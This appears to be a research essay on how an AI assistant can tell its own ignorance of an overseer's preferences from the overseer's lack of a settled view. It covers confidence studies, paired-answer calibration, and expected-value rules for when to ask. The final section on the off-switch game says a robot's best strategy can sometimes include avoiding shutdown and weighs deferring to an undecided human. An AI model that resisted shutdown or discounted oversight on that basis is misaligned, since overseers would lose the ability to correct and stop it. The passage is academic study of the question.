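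The link between doubt and inconsistency was weaker still in *Noisy Cognition and Intertemporal Choice* (Enke and Graeber, 2022), where people chose between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones. Each person completed twelve lists of choices, including two that appeared twice, and said after each list how certain they were. The correlation between doubt and variation across the repeats was about 0.17, both for food-delivery vouchers and for hypothetical money, so stated doubt accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how much people's answers changed. This probably understates the link, since someone who wavers can give the same answer twice by chance. In *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2025), the published successor to this working paper, doubt and inconsistency were both associated with being very impatient over short delays and much less so over long ones.

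People also differ in how readily they express doubt. Differences between people explained about half of the variation in cognitive uncertainty in the gambling and probability tasks. An agent should therefore compare an overseer's stated confidence with that overseer's usual level, since 80% may be a strong endorsement from one person and a warning from another.

Unsure people were also easier to sway. In the experiments on earlier and later rewards, people who expressed doubt were twice as likely to revise their decisions in line with professional economists' advice. If an agent recommends an option to an unsure overseer and she agrees, her agreement may reflect the recommendation more than any view she already held.

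### Eight reasons for being unsure

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether people who report low confidence in a choice see it as "improvable". The paper calls a choice improvable if someone with the same information, a full understanding of the person's aims and perfect powers of calculation would choose differently.

In their Experiment 2, 600 people each made ten choices between bags of coloured tickets. Five choices were risky, such as $14 for certain against a 50% chance of $30. The other five were risk-free because every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, but people had to work out at least one of the amounts from a formula, such as 0.5 × $30. Each risk-free choice had a right answer, since one bag was always worth more.

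After each choice, people rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers then selected each person's least confident choices, up to three risky and three risk-free, leaving out any rated 100. For each one, people rated the importance of eight possible reasons for their doubt from 1 to 7, and could also give weight to "other".

| Reason for doubt | What the person thinks | Implies an improvable choice? |
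|---|---|---|
| Unclear options | I may have misunderstood the options or their consequences | Yes |
| Misapplied criterion | My own way of deciding may favour the other option | Yes |
| Aims not thought through | I could have thought more carefully about what I want | Yes |
| Mental shortcut | I used a quick method that may have misled me | Yes |
| More than one view | There is probably more than one right way to see what I want | No |
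| Unknown feelings | I don't know how I will feel about each outcome | No |
| Risky choice | I can't be sure what my chosen option will give me | No |
| Toss-up | The options are almost equally good | No |

People might misunderstand these reasons, just as they might the confidence question. To reduce this risk, Bernheim and colleagues gave each reason a short label, a definition and an example about a man named Chris choosing between two social events. In the example for aims that haven't been thought through, Chris values different friends for different reasons but has never considered which reasons matter more.

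Participants then took a four-question test. Each question described someone's doubts about a decision in a new setting and offered three of the eight reasons as possible explanations. Participants earned an extra $1 for getting at least three answers right, and 83% did, compared with the 11% expected from guessing.

For risky choices, a reason implying that the choice could be improved ranked first in only 22% of cases, while a reason without that implication ranked first in 87%. These figures total more than 100% because the researchers counted every reason that tied for first. The riskiness of the chosen option was by far the most common top reason, at 50% of cases.

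The results for risk-free choices were very different. In 52% of cases, the top reason implied that the choice could be improved. The most common of these reasons were unclear options and mental shortcuts. So the same people, using the same confidence scale, meant different things by low confidence on different tasks. An agent that has learned what its overseer's doubts mean when she checks invoices can't assume they mean the same when she plans an event.

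Many of these doubts were probably mild, because the researchers asked about any rating below 100 that was among a person's lowest. In the main experiment, people rated their confidence below 50 in only 11% of risky choices. The reasons behind serious doubt could be different.

People may also have misunderstood the leading reason, the riskiness of their choice. Risk shouldn't trouble someone who takes a sure payment, because they know what they will get. Yet Bernheim and colleagues estimate that it was the main reason people doubted their choice in 26% of cases where they took a sure payment, compared with 50% where they took the gamble. Some who took a sure payment may have misread the reason or forgotten their choice, while others may have expected to regret missing the gamble or doubted that the researchers would pay.

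The broad result held when the question was reworded. In Experiment 3, 349 new people rated how certain they were that their choice was "actually your best decision, given your preferences and the available information". Both this wording and a check that people understood the question wasn't about their chances of winning came from earlier work by Enke and others. Reasons implying that a risky choice could be improved came top in 38% of cases, and other reasons came top in 81%. The riskiness of the chosen option still came top in 45%, even though 97% of people had passed the check at the first attempt.

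An agent that ignored its overseer's low-confidence answers could overestimate how cautious the overseer is. In the main experiment, people chose the safer option 43% of the time when their confidence was below 50, and 78% of the time otherwise.

### When an uncertain outcome makes the choice hard

Enke and Graeber question this interpretation in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"* (2026). They argue that people may cite an uncertain outcome because the uncertainty makes it harder to tell which option they prefer. If so, those people understood the confidence question, and their answers may well be unsettled.

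They repeated the survey with 206 people, and the uncertain outcome was again the most common leading reason, ranking first for 49% of unsure choices. They then asked people what they had meant by it. One option was "I don't know how much money I'll get", and the other was that not knowing this made them "uncertain about which lottery I prefer". Of those whose leading reason was the uncertain outcome, 74% chose the second option. With slightly different wording and 100 new people, the figure was 80%.

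If we accept these answers, people were unsure of their preference because the outcome was uncertain in about a third of all unsure choices. In only about an eighth, they mainly meant that they didn't know what they would win. However, the second option is close to the original confidence question, so some people may have picked it to seem consistent.

Enke and Graeber also point to an earlier dataset in which people answered the same question five times in a row. Across 948 choices between a sure payment and a gamble, more people changed their answers when the gamble's payouts were more spread out (a correlation of 0.53). This suggests that riskier outcomes make people less settled on an answer, although they could also have been hedging deliberately, as Agranov and Ortoleva's students did.

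Enke and Graeber also object that the list of reasons omitted the difficulty of working out which option one prefers, which they consider perhaps the most natural reason. They add that people explained their doubts 15–20 minutes after some of the choices and may have forgotten by then what had bothered them.

The two teams also disagree about what counts as improvable. Enke and Graeber imagine someone who is unsure how much risk they are willing to take but still makes the best choice they can. If nothing could resolve the doubt, even a perfect adviser with the same information would make the same choice. An overseer in this position might have no settled answer, and more thought would not give her one.

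### Following up on "I'm not sure"

Suppose an assistant asks the charity director whether to hold the summer fundraiser in a park or a hall, and she replies, "The park, I suppose, but I'm not sure." She may be unsure about the facts or the outcome, or she may find the venues almost equally good. She may also have more than one defensible aim, or an aim she has not yet thought through. The assistant could try to tell these possibilities apart with questions such as the following.

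| Source of doubt | Follow-up question | Reply that would suggest it | State of her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Is there anything you need to find out first? | "Does the park have step-free access?" | Unformed until she knows |
| Outcome | Knowing only what you know now, would you choose the park again tomorrow? | "Yes, I just can't tell whether it will rain." | Probably settled |
| Near-indifference | If the hall were £20 cheaper, would you switch? | "Yes, that would decide it." | Unsettled, with little at stake |
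| More than one aim | What would make each venue the right choice? | "The park is a better thank-you to volunteers and the hall would raise more. I could defend either." | Unsettled, perhaps because of incomparability |
| Aim not thought through | What do you most want from the event? | "I haven't really considered that." | Unformed |

The question about tomorrow matters most if the director mentions the weather. If she would choose the park again, she has accepted the risk of rain. If she can't say how much risk is worth taking, she is more like the people in Enke and Graeber's survey who were unsure which gamble they preferred.

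The form of the confidence question can also help identify near-indifference. A commuter who finds the 9.00 and 9.05 trains equally good should have little confidence that the 9.05 is the better choice, but she can be almost certain that the two are worth within 50p of each other to her. Someone who can't compare a museum visit with a hike would probably be unsure about both kinds of question, though none of these experiments checked this.

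The last two rows of the table are the hardest to tell apart, because a director who can defend either venue may not have asked herself which aim matters more.

Bernheim and colleagues have doubts about such follow-up questions. They think it may be reasonable to ask whether people understood the options and their consequences, and to disregard choices where people say they didn't. But they are unsure whether questions about subtler parts of a decision would be reliable enough, because it is hard to make sure everyone interprets them as intended. Even after definitions, examples and a paid test, 17% of their participants failed to classify three out of four cases correctly. Few overseers would sit through that much training, but an assistant can at least ask about a specific decision in plain words while the director still remembers why she hesitated.

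### Confident answers that rest on a misunderstanding

A person can also be highly confident without having a settled answer. Suppose the director says she is "completely sure" about signing a supplier's contract because she thinks it lasts one year, when it lasts five. She may give the same answer every day for a week, but she wouldn't stand by it once someone told her the real length. Bernheim and colleagues note that people often hold misconceptions confidently, and they use low confidence only as a possible reason to set a choice aside, never high confidence as a reason to trust one.

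Their main experiment offers some evidence of this. Participants filled in tables showing the chance of drawing each colour of ticket and what it paid. Among those who filled in the tables after making all their choices, people who described a risky option wrongly had been, if anything, slightly more confident (a correlation of −0.05 between confidence and accuracy). In risk-free tasks, confidence was somewhat higher when people had described the options correctly (0.20) and when they had chosen the larger payment (0.25).

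*Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2023) found similar variation across a range of reasoning problems. Confidence was closely correlated with performance on some problems, but uncorrelated or even negatively correlated on others. How well an overseer's confidence indicates accuracy may therefore depend on the kind of question.

A simple check is to have the overseer describe what she is agreeing to. In the main experiment, people who filled in the tables before each choice picked the smaller payment in 11% of risk-free tasks, compared with 24% for those who filled them in afterwards. Describing the options first probably helped people understand them.

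The tables also revealed many of the remaining mistakes. When people had filled them in correctly before choosing, they picked the larger payment 97% of the time, compared with 65% when their tables contained an error. But about a quarter of the wrong choices followed a correct table. Bernheim and colleagues suggest that some of these people distrusted their arithmetic and preferred an amount they could read off the screen. In such cases, asking people how confident they were might reveal a doubt that the description had missed.

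## Predicting two answers to the same question

An agent can use questions that the overseer has answered twice to estimate how much of its uncertainty is ignorance and how much comes from her lack of a settled view. If seeing her first answer improves the agent's prediction of the second, the agent was missing something about her view. If it doesn't, the agent could already predict her as well as anyone could.

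### Splitting a 50% forecast in two

Suppose the charity director's assistant has a pile of yes-or-no questions for her and gives each a 50% chance of a "yes". Some are about her diary, where she has firm rules the assistant hasn't learned. Others are about photographs, where her answer changes from day to day.

Let f be the director's own chance of saying "yes" to a particular question. It is 0 or 1 for the diary questions and about 0.5 for the photographs. The assistant can't tell the questions apart, so it knows only m, the average of f across the pile. Let s² be the variance of f across the pile, which measures how far the director's chances are from the assistant's forecast.

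The usual measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no answer is m(1 − m), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when m is 0.5. A variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, so the average of f² is m² + s². The average of f(1 − f), or E[f(1 − f)], is therefore m − m² − s². Rearranging gives

m(1 − m) = s² + E[f(1 − f)]

The first term on the right, s², measures the assistant's ignorance and would disappear if the assistant learned f for every question. The second term measures the randomness in the director's answers, which would remain even then.

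The assistant never observes f, but it can estimate s² from pairs of answers. Suppose the director answers afresh each time, so that her first answer has no influence on her second. The chance of two "yes" answers to a question is then f², which averages m² + s² across the pile. If the first answer told the assistant nothing about the second, this average would be only m². The difference is the covariance of the two answers, and it equals s². The share of questions on which the two answers agree is

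agreement rate = 1 − 2m(1 − m) + 2s²

When m is 0.5, this simplifies to 0.5 + 2s².

| Agreement rate | Assistant's ignorance, s² | Randomness in the director's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 85% | 0.175 | 0.075 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 |

If the director always repeats her answer, all of the assistant's uncertainty is ignorance. If her answers agree only half the time, she is in effect answering at random. If they agree 85% of the time, ignorance accounts for 70% of the uncertainty.

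These figures apply only when m is 0.5. If every request has a 90% chance of approval, two answers will agree 82% of the time even though the assistant has nothing left to learn.

### Why one answer per question is not enough

If the assistant gets only one answer per question, even thousands of answers won't show it which row of the table it is in, because half the answers are "yes" in every row. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts from X-rays whether a bone needs a cast. For a large group of scans, the model predicts a 50% chance that a cast is needed. Either every scan is ambiguous, or half the scans clearly show that a cast is needed and half clearly show that it isn't, but the model can't tell which are which.

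If one doctor labels each scan, half the labels will be "cast" whether the scans are ambiguous or clear. If two doctors label each scan independently, their labels will always match on clear scans, but all four combinations of labels will be equally common on ambiguous ones.

A better training method can't make up for the missing second answer. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains that no way of scoring predictions against ordinary data ensures that a model will honestly report how far its probabilities might be from the true ones, because the data contain only outcomes and not the true probabilities.

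*Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes a weaker standard that we can check with one answer per question. A model reports a range of possible values for f, and the actual share of "yes" answers must match the average of that range. But the assistant could pass even if it had the two groups of questions backwards, and reported that the director answers questions about her diary at random and has firm views on photographs. Half of her answers in each group would still be "yes".

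### Letting a model see the first answer

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this idea into a training method. They train a model on questions with two independent answers each. The model predicts the first answer from the question alone, then predicts the second with the first in view. They compare this to a student who peeks at someone else's work, which helps only if the student doesn't already know the answer. The model's ignorance is

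s² = p(yes) × [p(yes, after a first yes) − p(yes)]

In the 85% example, seeing a first "yes" raises the forecast of a second from 0.5 to 0.85, so s² is 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175.

After training on pairs of answers, the assistant doesn't have to ask the director a new question at all. It forecasts whether she will say "yes", then forecasts again supposing she has already said "yes" once. The forecast should rise from 50% to 100% for a diary question, because one answer would reveal her rule, but stay at 50% for a photograph. This works only if the assistant has learned that the two kinds of question differ. Otherwise, its second forecast will be the same for both, somewhere between 50% and 100%.

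The method works if the model has second-order calibration, meaning its stated doubt about its own probabilities matches how far off they are. Ordinary calibration requires only that the answer is "yes" for 70% of the questions the model rates at 70%. Second-order calibration also requires the model to report the correct variance of f among those questions.

Johnson and colleagues proved that a model is second-order calibrated exactly when its forecasts of pairs of answers are calibrated in the ordinary sense. When the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", a correct forecast of how often both answers will be "yes" gives the average of f², and subtracting m² leaves s². Conversely, m and s² determine how often each pair occurs. If m is 0.5 and s² is 0.175, both answers are "yes" 42.5% of the time, both are "no" 42.5% of the time, and they differ 15% of the time.

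Researchers can check forecasts of pairs against real pairs, even though they can't check a claim about f directly. The model can also use these forecasts to bound its own errors. Suppose a calibrated model gives each question in a group a 50% chance of "yes" and an s² of at most 0.0005. Then the true chance of "yes" is between 40% and 60% for at least 95% of those questions.

The model can also limit the risk of giving an answer that the overseer would never give. Johnson and colleagues take the ratio of the forecast made without seeing an answer to the forecast made after seeing it. In the 85% example, that is 0.5 / 0.85, or about 0.59, so the chance that the director would never say "yes" is at most 1 − 0.59, or 41%. For photographs the ratio is 1 and the risk is zero, since she might give either answer.

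### Images, digits of pi and a frozen lake

The first experiment used CIFAR-10H, a set of small pictures of things such as trucks and deer, each labelled by more than 50 people. The models predicted what share of people would choose each label. The researchers then compared each model's reported variance with its squared error, both summed over all ten labels.

The better of two pair-trained models had an average estimated variance of 0.054, against an actual error of 0.052. A more common approach is to train several models on the same data and treat their disagreement as a measure of ignorance. A group of eight models had an estimated variance of 0.014, but its actual error was 0.053. The researchers then made the task harder by scrambling part of each picture and adding labels. The pair-trained model's estimated variance was then 0.153, against an error of 0.150. The group's error rose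 to 0.148, but its estimated variance was still 0.014, so models trained on the same data can evidently give similar answers that are wrong.

The second experiment used a language model that learned to make true statements about digits of pi, such as "That's an even number". The model had seen early digits more often than late ones. For a late digit it hadn't learned, its ratio for "That's an even number" was 0.53, close to the 50% chance that an unknown digit is even. Its ratio for "That's the number six" was 0.29, which looks too high for a guess with a 10% chance of being right.

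Across 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was usually slightly below the limit that the ratio implied. However, some ratios were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few were around 10,000, mostly for garbled sentences. The researchers therefore suggest treating ratios well above 1 as a warning too.

The third experiment comes closest to the case where a settled answer exists but the agent can't see it. A model learned to cross a grid by imitating experts, who could take shortcuts over a frozen lake. The experts always knew which part of the lake was unsafe, but the model could see it only half the time. When it couldn't, the experts' routes looked random to the model, and simple imitation would sometimes have led it across the unsafe part.

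During training, the model saw pairs of routes from experts who were avoiding the same patch, so it learned that when the patch was hidden, seeing one route would help it predict the other. With a rule that rejected any route that helped in this way, the model kept to paths that were always safe. When it could see the patch, it crossed the lake as freely as the experts did.

### A test with a supplied answer

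An ordinary language model may react to a supplied answer in a similar way, even without training on independent pairs. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) first tested this in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, using artificial questions whose answers were 0 or 1. Some questions had a fixed answer that a model could memorise. For the rest, the researchers drew a new answer at random each time the question came up.

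They trained a small language model on these questions, then showed it a question and a supplied answer. If the question had a fixed answer that the model didn't know, the model became more likely to repeat the supplied answer, whether or not it was correct, but if the question had random answers, the model's prediction hardly changed. This was an easy test, because every question began with a digit showing which kind it was, whereas an overseer's questions have no such label.

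On real text, the researchers used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. If the larger model was confident about the next word, they counted the smaller model's uncertainty as ignorance. They then inserted the smaller model's own guesses into its prompt to see whether it would copy them. With the smallest LLaMA model, this test scored 0.68–0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.52–0.56 for the model's initial uncertainty alone. With Pythia, another family of models, the test did little better than guessing.

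These results suggest that some language models partly represent the difference between what they don't know and what nobody could predict. An agent could use this as a rough clue when it has no repeated answers to the same question. But a model that copies a wrong answer as readily as a right one may only be suggestible, so training on real pairs of answers seems safer.

### How many answers, and how many pairs

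Two answers per question are enough to estimate s² and the average randomness, but not how that randomness is spread across questions. Suppose one director has firm answers to 70% of the questions in the pile and tosses a coin for the rest. Another has a view on every question but departs from it at random 8% of the time. Half of the firm answers are "yes" in each case. Each director would give the same answer twice on 85% of the questions, so the assistant would get the same s² for both, even though the first has no settled view on many questions and the second may only be careless.

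In this example, asking three times wouldn't help either, because all three answers would match about equally often for both directors. Asking four times would help, because the first director's answers would split two against two on about 11% of questions and the second's on about 3%.

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues provide the general theory. With k answers per question, a model can recover the first k moments of the distribution of f. The first moment is the average of f, the second is the average of f², and so on. In an experiment with CIFAR-10H, they estimated how ambiguous people found each picture, using between one and many labels per picture. More labels made the estimates more accurate, and going beyond two still brought a significant gain. The pictures where the model was most clearly at fault mainly showed objects from odd angles or closely cropped, which people still recognised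 easily.

Measuring s² precisely also takes many pairs. In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) studied how quickly estimates of a model's second-order calibration error improve with more data. Their method multiplies the two answers in each pair, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and averages the products to estimate the average of f². With n pairs, the error shrinks at roughly 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many pairs. They proved that no method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor. The result holds for a model whose outputs have a little random noise added. Without some such restriction, more data might not make the measurement more accurate.

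The same method can correct a model's reported variance. In a simulation by Ciosek and colleagues, the reported variance of a poorly trained group of models had a correlation of only 0.10 with the true variance. A correction based on 20,000 pairs raised the correlation to 0.74.

They also tried the method on 300 items about the weather, each with 20 votes from crowdworkers, to find those on which two new workers were most likely to disagree. Among the top 5% of items, the method found 46.4 disagreements per 100, compared with 30.9 for the best alternative and 49.8 for perfect knowledge. The votes were real, but the researchers constructed the model's scores in a way that made most simpler methods useless, so the advantage may be smaller elsewhere.

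A single overseer can't supply 20,000 pairs, but a rough estimate for one broad group of questions takes far fewer. Suppose the director answers 100 questions twice, the assistant rates them all at 50%, and her two answers match on 85. The margin of error for the agreement rate is about seven percentage points, so s² is probably between 0.14 and 0.21. That is precise enough to show that the assistant has a lot to learn, but 100 questions are too few to give separate figures for ten kinds of question.

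### Reward models that assume the answer

Developers of reward models usually have one recorded choice per comparison, so they have to separate the two kinds of uncertainty by assumption. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares several ways for reward models to report uncertainty, is unusually clear about this. It adopts the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot answer a fixed value and attributes all the randomness to people's choices. Any uncertainty about the values therefore counts as the reward model's ignorance.

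This can go wrong when a reward model can't tell two kinds of question apart. Suppose ten reward models all fail to distinguish the director's diary questions from the photograph questions, and all predict that she says "yes" half the time. All ten estimate that "yes" and "no" have equal value to her, so their measured ignorance is close to zero. The formula then attributes all the uncertainty to her choices, although she has firm rules about her diary. The calibration tests in *RewardUQ* compare predicted and actual choices, so they wouldn't reveal the mistake, but a second answer to each question would.

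Some researchers instead let the values vary at random, which, as *RewardUQ* explains, pulls the predicted choice rates towards 50%. But a small, steady difference in value can then predict the same choice rate as a larger, noisier one, so single answers still can't show which is correct.

### Has anyone tried this with one person's preferences?

No published study appears to have used pair prediction to distinguish an agent's ignorance from one person's indecision. The image and weather labels came from different people, and the other experiments used artificial data or demonstrations in a simple game.

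The nearest precedent comes from psychological research on choices between gambles. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency to test models of risky decision*, use a theory that separates errors from changes of mind. They ask participants the same questions more than once within a block of trials and again in later blocks. The theory assumes that a person's true preferences can change between blocks but not within one, so any reversal within a block is an error.

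Suppose the director gives matching answers to 95% of questions repeated within an hour and 85% of those repeated a week later. On this theory, errors alone would make 5% of her answers differ at either interval, and the rest of the difference implies that her preference changed on about 11% of the questions over the week. Keswani and colleagues' kidney survey would suit this analysis because it repeated comparisons both within and between sessions.

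Critics said that the theory would be untestable if it let true preferences change between blocks. Birnbaum (2013) replied that the theory still makes predictions that data can contradict. An article on dominance and transitivity describes an experiment in which 22 people answered each question 60 times, which gave researchers enough answers to study each person separately.

However, this theory cannot represent someone who lacks a preference. According to an article on the individual true and error model, the theory assumes that a person always has a true preference and makes errors at a rate between 0 and 0.5. A director who tosses a coin would therefore appear to have a preference and an error rate close to 0.5. The theory also describes questions the person has already answered, whereas an agent mostly needs to predict answers to new ones.

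### Memory and changes of mind

Pair prediction relies on the director answering afresh each time. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it, the agent will overestimate its own ignorance. Suppose she has no view on any of the photographs, but 70% of the time she repeats her first answer from memory. Otherwise she tosses a coin, which matches her first answer half the time. Her answers then agree 85% of the time, and the agent calculates an s² of 0.175 when the correct figure is zero. In general, if she repeats herself from memory a share r of the time, the covariance of her answers is s² + r × E[f(1 − f)].

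Survey researchers face the same problem. In *Memory Effects*, Rettig, Blom and Höhne (2023) tested how well people could reproduce answers about beliefs, attitudes and behaviour that they had given earlier in the same survey. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023) looked at recall after four months and tried to separate it from other reasons for repeating an answer, such as an unchanged attitude.

Waiting longer makes the director less likely to recall her first answer but gives her more time to change her mind. Suppose she has a firm answer to every question but permanently changes 15% of them before the agent asks again. Her answers again agree 85% of the time, and the agent concludes that 30% of its uncertainty comes from randomness in her answers, even though she had a settled answer both times. As with the sacrifice dilemmas, a third answer would help identify lasting changes. The agent could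 also disguise the repeats by changing the order or the details, but then it may measure her sensitivity to framing instead.

Mood creates a similar difficulty when the two answers are given close together. If a donor's letter has just made the director keen on photographs, two answers from that afternoon will probably match, even though her view is unsettled.

### Pairs from different people

It is much easier to ask two people once than to ask one person twice, and most datasets with several answers per question use different people. They therefore measure whether people agree with each other, rather than whether each person has a settled view. Suppose 100 charity directors each have a firm view on whether annual reports should open with a photograph, and half say "yes". Answers from two different directors will agree about half the time, which looks like randomness, even though each director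 would always give the same answer. If an assistant works for one of these directors and doesn't know her view, its uncertainty comes entirely from its own ignorance, because her view is settled.

Research on reward models often treats disagreement between people as uncertainty in the preferences themselves. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four datasets with several annotations per comparison and treats disagreement as "a natural signal for modeling preference uncertainty". *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) classes variation in people's annotations as aleatoric. This approach may be reasonable for a chatbot that must give everyone the same answer, but for an agent with one overseer, it could make the overseer's firm views look like indecision.

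A developer could still train on answers from many people, provided that both answers in each pair came from the same person. A model trained on these pairs might learn which kinds of question people tend to waver on. An agent could then adjust its estimates using a smaller number of repeated answers from its own overseer.

### New questions, slips and habits

An agent most needs help with questions that the overseer has never answered, so the agent has no pairs of answers to them. It has to generalise from similar questions, and the guarantees in *Experts Don't Cheat* hold only on average across questions like those in the training data, not for any particular question. Johnson and colleagues also offer a way to correct a poorly calibrated model using a separate set of pairs, but their demonstration used a million pairs.

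The choice of training questions also matters. The director might answer questions about photographs and fonts twice to help her assistant calibrate its forecasts, but she is unlikely to do the same for a question about closing a branch office. If she wavers more on trivial questions, an agent trained on them would expect her to waver on important ones too. It might then assume she is undecided about the closure when she has a firm view, and so not ask her.

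Even a perfect estimate of f wouldn't show whether the director has a settled view, because lapses can make a firm view look random and habit can make her answers steady when she has no view. If she approves every request marked "routine" without opening it, the agent could open one with her and ask whether she still approves.

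## What asking is worth when the overseer has no settled answer

Suppose an agent must choose between X and Y. It gains 10 points if it picks the option its overseer would later endorse and loses 10 if it picks the other. It gives each option a 50% chance of being right, so guessing is worth 0 on average. Asking a question loses it 2 points, mostly to account for the overseer's time.

If the overseer has a settled answer, the agent can ask, learn which option is right and gain 10, so asking is worth 10 − 2 = 8. If her reply would be a coin flip unrelated to what she would later endorse, the agent will be right half the time whether it asks or not, so asking is worth −2.

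The agent usually won't know which case it is in. Let q be the probability that the overseer has a settled answer, which the agent could estimate roughly from repeated answers to similar questions. Then

value of asking = q × 10 + (1 − q) × 0 − 2 = 10q − 2

The agent should therefore ask only if q is above 0.2. If q is 0.9 for the charity director's Sunday meetings and 0.1 for the photograph in her annual report, asking about the meetings is worth 7 and asking about the photograph is worth −1.

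The threshold is the loss from asking divided by the gain from a right answer, so it falls as the stakes rise. With 1,000 at stake instead of 10, the agent should ask whenever q is above 0.002. An assistant should therefore ask about closing a branch office even if it strongly suspects that the director hasn't made up her mind.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that a question can also be useful because its answer lets the assistant ask a better one. If the overseer replies "I haven't seen the drafts yet", that doesn't help the assistant choose between X and Y, but the assistant learns that it should send the drafts and ask again later. A question that allows this kind of reply is more useful than one that accepts only X or Y.

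### Recording a coin flip as a firm view

A random answer does more harm if the agent records it as evidence of a stable view. Suppose the assistant assumes that the director's replies match her settled view 95% of the time. She says "yes" to the photograph, and the assistant's confidence in "yes" rises from 50% to 95%. Acting on "yes" now appears to be worth 9 (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10). Certainty would be worth 10, so another question could add at most 1 and would still subtract 2, and the assistant never asks again. If her reply was a coin flip, the real chance of "yes" is still 50%, and the assistant's later decisions will be no better than guesses.

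An assistant that allowed for the overseer being undecided would learn less from the same reply. With q at 0.3, one "yes" should raise its confidence only to 65% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5). Acting would then be worth 3 and certainty would add another 7, so it could be worth asking her again once she has had time to think.

### What to do instead of asking

The best alternative to asking depends on why the overseer has no settled answer. Near-indifference is the easiest case because so little is at stake. If the difference between the 9.00 and 9.05 trains is worth less than 20p to a commuter, even a perfectly reliable answer isn't worth an interruption, and the agent can book either train.

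An overseer who has not formed a view needs information or time to form one. Suppose the assistant sends the director two drafts of the annual report and waits a day before asking, which together reduce the payoff by 4. If there is a 70% chance that she will then have a view she would stand by, the expected payoff is 0.7 × 10 − 4 = 3, compared with −2 for asking immediately.

In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained assistants for this situation. Their example is someone who wants a personal essay with a "unique tone" but can't say what kind. One draft feels too emotional and the next too distant. The writer realises only after several more turns that the essay should be restrained but still personally revealing.

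For training, Kim and colleagues built a simulated user that has wishes ranging from vague to specific and can mention only those it has discovered so far. If it knows only that a poem should feature a pet, it can't answer "What type of pet?", but it may discover that it wants a cat by reading a draft about one. When the researchers simply instructed two existing language models to help users discover what they wanted, one mostly asked questions the simulated users couldn't answer, and did worse than without the instruction. The other offered concrete options and did better.

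The simulator makes this result likely, since its users can't answer open questions about wishes they haven't discovered. But in a study with 75 crowdworkers, people were also more satisfied with the trained assistant and finished sooner. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limitation. The simulated wishes exist from the start, whereas real people may form theirs during the conversation. If both drafts of the annual report open with a photograph, the director may never consider opening with a letter.

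People may also give a clear answer that covers only part of what they want. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), which describes an AI interviewer that helps people design their own feeds, cites research on people who set up automatic rules for their devices. They often choose simple rules because these cover the only parts of their goals they can easily express. An assistant that receives a simple rule early on should be prepared for the overseer to revise it.

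More time may not help with incomparability, such as when the director can't say whether thanking volunteers or raising money matters more for the summer fundraiser. Suppose she would score the venues as follows.

| Venue | Value for thanking volunteers | Value for raising money |
|---|---|---|
| Park | 10 | −10 |
| Hall | −10 | 10 |
| Hall with a garden | 4 | 4 |

The hall with a garden isn't the best venue for either aim, but she could accept it whichever aim she put first. An agent that can find such an option doesn't need her to rank the other two venues.

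If there is no such option, the agent can look for one that is easy to reverse. Suppose it provisionally books the park, and switching to the hall later would reduce the value by 3. The booking is then worth 10 if the director comes to favour the park and 7 if she comes to favour the hall. If both are equally likely, the average is 8.5, slightly more than the 8 that the agent would get by asking an overseer with a settled answer. This assumes that she notices the booking in time and that it does no harm before she changes it. If she never comes to favour either venue, she still has one that she can defend.

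### The off-switch game

A similar calculation applies when an AI decides whether to let a person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is unsure how much an action is worth to a human. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human can allow the action or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0.

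Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance the action is worth 10 to the human and a 20% chance it is worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 6 on average. A human with a settled answer would allow the action if it was good and stop it if it was bad, so waiting for her decision is worth 8. If she would decide by tossing a coin, the action would go ahead half the time and waiting would be worth only 3.

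If the probability that the human has a settled answer is q, waiting is worth 8q + 3(1 − q), which is more than 6 only if q is above 0.6. This threshold is higher than 0.2 even though waiting carries no penalty. The robot's own guess is already good, so a random veto does more harm than it would if the robot had no idea what to do.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never does worse by waiting for a rational human, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. They also derived a formula for humans who make mistakes. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

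gain from waiting = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(override)

Here π′ is how quickly the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and P(override) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. For a human who tosses a coin, π′ is zero, so only the loss remains. The paper's example of a human who shouldn't have an off switch is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The formula treats an undecided adult like the toddler, despite how different they are, if their decisions are equally unrelated to the action's value.

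*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when a robot knows things a human doesn't, their best joint strategy can include the robot sometimes avoiding shutdown, even if the human is rational and has a settled view.

### An overseer who can't rank the options

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) extends this analysis to an overseer who is rational but has several values and no fixed way to trade them off. In this version, a robot learns from her past choices and can then carry out a new plan, keep the status quo or defer to her.

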